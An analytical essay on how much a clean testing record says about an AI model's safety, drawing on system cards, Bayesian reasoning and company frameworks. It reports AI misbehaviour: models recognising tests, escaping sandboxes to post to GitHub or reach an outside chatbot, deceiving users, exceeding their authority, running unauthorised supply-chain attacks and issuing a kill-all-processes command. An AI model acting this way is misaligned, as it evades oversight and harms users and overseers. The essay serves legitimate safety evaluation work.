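Christiano's confidence that explanations exist comes from a principle Gowers proposed for mathematics, that any apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which transform a string of binary digits in a way that can always be undone. For a circuit that acts on strings of 3*n* digits, the surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

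For *n* = 10, there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns final zeros into final ones.

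The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short explanation and either accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the property must have some short explanation that makes the program accept, and 99% of random circuits must have none. Without the allowance for the other 1%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most computer scientists believe is false.

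ARC thinks the computational no-coincidence conjecture is probably true but, if so, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, don't settle whether it is true, but they take a step towards a version for neural networks. They show when wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, which is needed to calculate how surprising a property is. They think a proof would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable traces in a network, while a refutation would suggest that some AI models contain parts nobody can interpret.

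Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it or that it would be reassuring. A long clean record is a striking regularity and must have some explanation, but that could be either that the model avoids harm or that it recognizes tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether people could understand the explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. ARC expects many explanations to be too complicated for people to understand and wants algorithms to use them instead. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of finding one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network of the same size.

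### What system cards learn from internals

In system cards, researchers use *interpretability*, the study of how networks compute, for a more limited purpose. They look for activations associated with a concept, such as being in a test, and check whether those activations appear while the model works.

This has changed what some good test results mean. Suppose that a model refuses a series of harmful requests and never mentions a test. From the transcripts, it seems likely to refuse real users too. In testing Claude Mythos Preview, as Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains, Anthropic also searched the activations for test recognition that the model hadn't put into words. As noted earlier, suppressing this recognition made the model more willing to help with harmful requests but had little effect on deception. Its refusals in tests therefore deserve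 less weight than the transcripts suggest, because some of them seem to have depended on recognizing the test. Its low rates of deception deserve slightly more, since they survived a check that might have raised them. (The suppression may also have disturbed something else that the model uses to recognize harmful requests.)

Internal evidence can also change how we interpret failures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The model's activations indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. That makes it less likely that the model had misunderstood what was allowed, a problem that clearer instructions might fix.

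At present, internal evidence gives better grounds for lowering confidence in a safety claim than for raising it. A sign that a model recognises tests is a definite reason for doubt, much as Ingham's work gave a reason to doubt the Mertens conjecture before it was refuted. Finding no such sign is like finding no failures in behavioural tests, and its weight depends on whether the researchers looked for the right thing.

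Internal evidence is not the main argument for safety either. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of these is a general theory of how the network produces its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 likewise bases the higher risk rating mentioned earlier on incidents in cybersecurity tests, not on a discovery about a model's internals.

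### Explanations need testing too

An explanation of a network is usually partial, and researchers usually check it by comparing its predictions with what the network does on a sample of inputs. If the predictions match on 10,000 random inputs, the explanation could still be wrong on up to 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, so it could miss a mechanism that acts once in a million inputs. Similarly, in ARC's example of three independent conditions, researchers could not rely on the figure of 10^−18 if they had checked the independence on only a few million samples. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to combining several versions of a program.

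*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that *circuits*, parts of a network that are supposed to account for a behaviour, could match the network exactly on all the data used to find them and then fail to match it on a single new input. Keeping nearly the whole network could restore the match, but then the circuit no longer simplified anything.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour, so researchers who find one can't assume that it shows what the network will do on other inputs.

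Different networks can also reach the same behaviour in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks trained on the odd-or-even task described above, all with perfect accuracy. To locate where a network stores its running answer, the researchers replaced the activations of some of its units with those from a different string, then checked whether the final answer changed to match. The number of units they had to replace to get a match over 90% of the time varied between networks, and it could change during training while accuracy stayed the same. An explanation of one model may therefore not apply to its successor, even if the two have identical test results.

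Mathematical guarantees about circuits exist, but they depend on the standard the researchers choose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an algorithm that provably finds a circuit from which no single component can be removed without violating a chosen standard of faithfulness. If the standard covers only some inputs, the guarantee doesn't apply to the others.

### What a proof covers

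A full proof avoids these problems because it covers every case it mentions. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the software first. Such work used to be extremely slow. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

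One of the new results is a proof that single-threaded test programs (programs that do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If that size were 1,000 bytes, the proof would cover about 10^2408 inputs, more than any amount of testing could cover. An AI model wrote the proofs, but that does not make them less trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the program that checks a proof is small and itself verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof.

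The result does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or errors other than the ones specified. Within those limits it holds in every case, so no one has to estimate how often the inputs occur in real use.

Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model behaves safely, and the first obstacle is stating what to prove. A memory error is a precise condition inside a computer, but whether an answer is harmful often depends on who reads it and what they do next. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising such judgements by defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that a second model answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. A proof about that event would be about the second model's answers, including its mistakes.

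The calculations are also too hard. People write ordinary software in parts with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one part at a time, but training doesn't divide a model's weights this way. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* found that even circuits extracted from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, were too hard for automatic checkers when translated directly. The researchers succeeded only after removing some of the model's operations and replacing its attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, with a restricted program. They concluded that people have to design a model to be verifiable instead of trying to verify an ordinary one afterwards.

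Even with a definition and enough computing power, the universal claim would probably be false, because a language model rarely gives a harmful answer a probability of exactly zero. A proof could at most establish an upper limit on how often such a model fails over a stated range of inputs.

Proof is more practical for the ordinary software around a model. A verified operating-system core such as seL4 can stop a program from using files and network connections without permission. Nobody has to predict what the model will try, but the protection depends on the hardware working as assumed and on people setting the permissions correctly.

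## How much weight should a clean record get in a safety decision?

A clean record deserves weight only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been likely to fail the tests. We can calculate that weight with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, using an estimate made before testing of how likely the model is to be unsafe and an estimate of how likely an unsafe model is to pass.

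### The floor under clean tests

A model is unsafe, in this example, if it fails often enough or badly enough somewhere in real use that nobody should release it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing, and half of unsafe models fail only in conditions the testers never sample. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be safe, 50 would fail in the sampled conditions, and 50 would fail only in other conditions.

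Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and 50 of those fail in the sampled conditions. If a model drawn from the 1,000 passes unlimited tests in those conditions, it can't be one of those 50. That leaves 950 models, of which 50 are unsafe, so the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10% to about 5.3%. More tests of the same kind can't lower it further, because the remaining 50 unsafe models pass them as reliably as the safe models do.

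The *hidden share* is the share of unsafe models that fail only in unsampled conditions. If it is one tenth instead of a half, 10 of the remaining 910 models are unsafe, or 1.1%. If it is nine tenths, 90 of the remaining 990 are unsafe, or 9.1%. The table shows how quickly testing reaches these floors if the other unsafe models each fail 1% of the tests.

| Clean tests | Hidden share one tenth | Hidden share one half | Hidden share nine tenths |
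|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds. Before testing, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model is safe. A clean record multiplies those odds by the chance that a safe model passes, divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. With unlimited tests, the first chance is 1 and the second is the hidden share, so

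odds after testing = odds before testing ÷ hidden share

If the hidden share is one half, the odds double to 18 to 1, but if it is nine tenths, they rise only to 10 to 1, even after a billion clean tests.

Another million tests of the old kind would leave the chance that the model is unsafe at 5.3%, but tests in new kinds of conditions can lower it. Suppose half of the 50 remaining unsafe models would fail in a new kind of condition. Once the model has passed enough of the new tests, 25 of the 925 remaining models are unsafe, or 2.7%. If the models that fail there do so at least 1% of the time, passing 500 new tests brings the figure close to 2.7%.

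The new conditions have to differ in something that the hidden failures depend on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in), found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation. A half-hour test would have ended before the escape, no matter how many times OpenAI repeated it.

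Nobody knows the hidden share for a new model. A developer could estimate it roughly by recording how often tests missed the problem in past models that turned out to be unsafe. That average would have the same weakness as a failure rate for conjectures, because it mixes very different kinds of failure. The hidden share is probably tiny for rude answers, since almost any large sample of conversations would reveal them. It could be most of the total for sabotage that a model would attempt only with a real chance of success. Clean results from one test suite can therefore justify a lot of confidence that a model won't be rude, but very little that it won't attempt sabotage.

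Whether 5.3% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do *k* times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below

1/(*k* + 1)

If *k* is 10, the threshold is 9.1%. The model was too risky at 10% but is acceptable at 5.3%, so the clean record changes the decision. If *k* is 50, the threshold is about 2%, so 5.3% is still too risky and the developer needs more varied tests, other evidence or a way to limit the harm.

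### Where models differ from conjectures

A long clean record can mislead, as it has with some conjectures about numbers, but AI models differ from those conjectures in ways that can make a clean record stronger or weaker evidence.

A clean record carries more weight in AI testing than in mathematics because testers can draw conditions at random from real use, while mathematicians can only check numbers that are small compared with almost all the rest. If ten thousand tests drawn at random from last month's conversations turn up no failures, they justify an upper limit on the failure rate in similar conversations. Checking even numbers gives no comparable guarantee about all even numbers, however many are checked. The testers' advantage lasts as long as next month's users resemble last month's.

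Testers can also search for failures. Mathematicians do this too, but until recently they had no practical way to search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Testers can tempt a model, pressure it, or have other models attack it, and learn from each attempt. If a search would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model, finding none adds weight to a clean record. This is Mayo's condition for a severe test. If a search would expose 80% of the 50 hidden models in the example, finding nothing lowers the risk from 5.3% to 1.1%. Developers can estimate that percentage by training flaws into some models and counting how many of those models the searchers expose.

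One failure doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, whereas one counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture. If a coding agent makes an embarrassing mistake once in 20,000 tasks, its developer can apologise and fix it. Being able to tolerate such failures doesn't strengthen the evidence, but it means the developer often needs only a modest claim about the failure rate, which a clean record can support. This difference from mathematics disappears when one failure would be a catastrophe, and it shrinks when millions of copies of a model share the same flaw.

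Developers train models on tasks that resemble their tests, and they revise a model that fails. This lowers the weight of a clean record, sometimes to almost nothing. In the example of the 1,000 models, if the developer retrains each of the 50 that fail until it passes, the training might remove the cause of the failure in half of them and only the behaviour that the tests detect in the other half. All 1,000 models would then pass, but 75 would be unsafe, including the 50 whose problems were hidden from the start and 25 whose problems the retraining has hidden. A model that passes would have a 7.5% chance of being unsafe, compared with 5.3% for one that passed without retraining.

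In this example, the final pass is no evidence, because every model eventually passes. The repairs lowered the risk from 10% to 7.5%. To learn whether a repair worked, developers need tests that weren't used in training. OpenAI reports some encouraging evidence from its long-running model. It built new tests from the failures that staff had seen and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

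A clean record also carries less weight because a model, unlike a number, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In the calculation, a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests counts as hidden, even if every task in the tests is also common in real use. Tests that it can't distinguish from real use might expose it, but adding more tests or making them harder doesn't.

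A clean record for one version of a model supports a claim about the next only to the extent that the two are alike, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Developers replace a model every few months and change its tools and instructions in between, so clean results don't accumulate the way checks of a mathematical conjecture do. Goldbach's conjecture hasn't changed since a search confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18 in 2012, so that result still counts in full.

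These differences make a clean record more valuable than a long verified range for common failures in familiar kinds of use. For rare and severe failures, the possibility that the model detected the tests or has hidden flaws probably outweighs these advantages, unless the testers have searched hard and know how likely their search was to find such failures.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

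The table starts with the claims that a clean record supports best and ends with the one that it can't establish.

| Claim | What clean tests contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses, in conditions like those tested | About 3,000 independent tests support it at 95% confidence | Random sampling, and a grader that catches nearly all failures |
| The same rate in real use that differs from the tests in known ways | Support that weakens as the mismatch grows | Figures on how common each condition is in use, and direct tests of the neglected ones |
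| The same rate in conditions that nobody has listed | A reduction in risk down to the floor | Varied tests, forecasts that came true in earlier changes of conditions, and a limited release with monitoring |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion uses | Almost nothing, unless testers can run billions of realistic tests | A tested method for estimating rare failures, or safeguards that work when the model fails |
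| No grave failure by a model that may recognise tests | Very little | Tests it can't tell from real use, internal evidence, and limits on what it can do |
| No failure on any input | No proof, only the absence of a known exception | A proof, which is impossible if the claim is false, as it probably is for language models |

If a developer states which claim it is making, outsiders can judge whether its evidence supports that claim. The requirements are cumulative. A good estimate of how common each condition is in real use doesn't help if the grader misses half the failures, and internal evidence from the later rows can't make up for skipping the random sampling in the first.

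### What companies accept as evidence

OpenAI's main safety rules, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, are based on how dangerous a model's abilities could be. They don't require a clean record as such. If OpenAI judges that the abilities reach a level called High, it does not deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If they reach Critical, it must also have strong enough safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject its recommendations.

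A failure to find a dangerous ability is also a kind of clean record. One convincing demonstration can establish that a model has an ability, but a series of failed attempts may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or gave up too early. In August 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it sensibly paused some training before it was sure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company by September 1 that Astra did reach that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

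OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the three stages a model now goes through: research, use by staff, and release to the public. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account.

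OpenAI gives behavioural evidence more weight at each stage from research to public release. During research, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models off the internet and monitors everything they do. Before staff can use a model outside that isolation, it has to pass alignment tests. Some check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay past Codex tasks to measure how the model usually behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews monitoring alerts from staff use.

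This order makes sense because the early stages don't depend on a claim that nobody can yet support. A clean record matters most at the move from research to staff use, when the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. It is also a large change in conditions, which makes earlier tests less informative. However, staff use gives the company a sample of real work before the public gets access.

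OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. On September 20, a research model working on a search task found a flaw in the settings of its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The monitoring worked when the isolation failed, but the response was slow. Jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

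But the company also has to judge these layers largely by how they perform in tests. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. But if one action in 1,000 defeats all of them for the same reason, the true figure is at least one in 1,000, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this. The safety engineers ran into this problem when they had several teams write the same program and the versions failed together.

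A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main advantage is that someone has to write down each step. In a safety case for Astra, the step from "it left the honeypots alone" to "it will respect limits in a customer's account" would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could see if that evidence was missing.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Anthropic's August risk report is closer to a safety case than a set of test scores would be, because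 it combines alignment tests with three other grounds, including experience with earlier models.

Outside testers can reduce the hidden share by trying conditions that the developer overlooked or did not want to try. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could be an improvement on the three days Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra, if the assessors get enough time and can choose their own tests.

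### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

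The company could make this decision from tests alone because a failure needs much less interpretation than a pass. If a model deceives people in a reasonably realistic test, we know it deceives people in some conditions. We don't have to infer anything about conditions that nobody tried.

The example of the 1,000 models shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every model that is unsafe in the sampled conditions fails the test suite, and every other model has a 1% chance of failing it, perhaps through a grader's mistake. On average, 59.5 models then fail, of which 50.5 are unsafe. A failed suite raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 85%, while a clean one lowers it to 5.3%. If release requires that chance to be below 2%, a failure is enough to rule out release, but a clean record is not enough to justify it.

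Not every failed test should stop a release. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a fuller account of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the overall rate. AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them. The result therefore shows that Astra needs those filters, or something equally good, but it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed with the filters on.

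Astra often suspected that these scenarios were simulations. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team (a group that tries to provoke failures), did not think this excused its behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes him as saying that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets "it stated were real". A model's recognition of a test can be a better reason to discount good behaviour than bad behaviour, because a model that attacks when unsure whether a target is real may attack a real one.

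OpenAI has said it will use the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on these failings. A revised version that passes the same tests deserves less credit than one that passed the first time. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a suite by luck. If the developer makes five small changes that don't fix the problem and tests the model after each, the chance that at least one version passes is 67%, assuming the results are independent. A developer can avoid this by keeping some tests in reserve and publishing how many versions failed.

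Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should have the power to make it alone. The developer loses money if it holds back its best model, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor with the same test results might also have released the model. These are good reasons to involve someone outside the company in the decision. They matter even more when a model has a clean record, because a developer that wants to release it has an incentive to treat passing as stronger evidence than it is.

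### Does the discount make testing pointless?

Someone who has to ship a product could object that if unlimited testing only lowers the risk from 10% to 5.3%, and the 5.3% depends on a hidden share that nobody can measure, a critic can always claim that the remaining risk is too high. Every new drug, aircraft and employee eventually meets untested conditions, and people still approve drugs, fly and hire. A developer also can't learn how a model behaves in real use without releasing it, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* favours "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

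The objection is right that the possibility of a hidden failure is not enough to reject a model, since no finite set of tests could rule one out. A critic who thinks the hidden share is large should give a reason, such as signs that the model recognises tests or an important kind of use that the tests left out.

Testing is still useful despite the discount. In the example, it removes almost half of the risk, and for common failures it can remove nearly all of it. Tests also find problems that developers go on to fix, and they can stop a bad release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A test can therefore be well worth running even if passing it proves little.

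A developer can still deploy a model despite this discount by starting with a few users, watching closely and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. This lets the developer observe the model in conditions nobody had sampled while the stakes are still low. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. It noticed the failures during limited staff use, paused access, built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. In the several weeks between then and July 20, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

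The rule of three shows how fast such an expansion can reasonably go. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the rule's upper limit for the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, another 10,000 uses would produce about three failures on average, and 100,000 uses would produce about 30. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Several clean weeks are likewise a fair basis for several more weeks of similar use, but a poor one for years of use by the general public.

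This approach works only for failures that happen early and that people notice and can undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. That leak did no obvious damage, but leaking a stolen password or instructions for a weapon might have done a great deal.

The weight a clean record deserves also depends on how the company grades near misses. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents with its new safeguards, it rated everything they missed as low severity. This included a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command had no effect because it timed out. The incident was minor if graded by its outcome, but the attempt is better evidence of what the model might do next time.

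A gradual release also can't rule out failures that would appear only at full scale or when the model has much more power. If such a failure would be catastrophic, the developer can't wait for the first example. The developer then needs another kind of evidence, or has to limit the model's access so that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If neither is possible, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody should deploy the model for that use yet.
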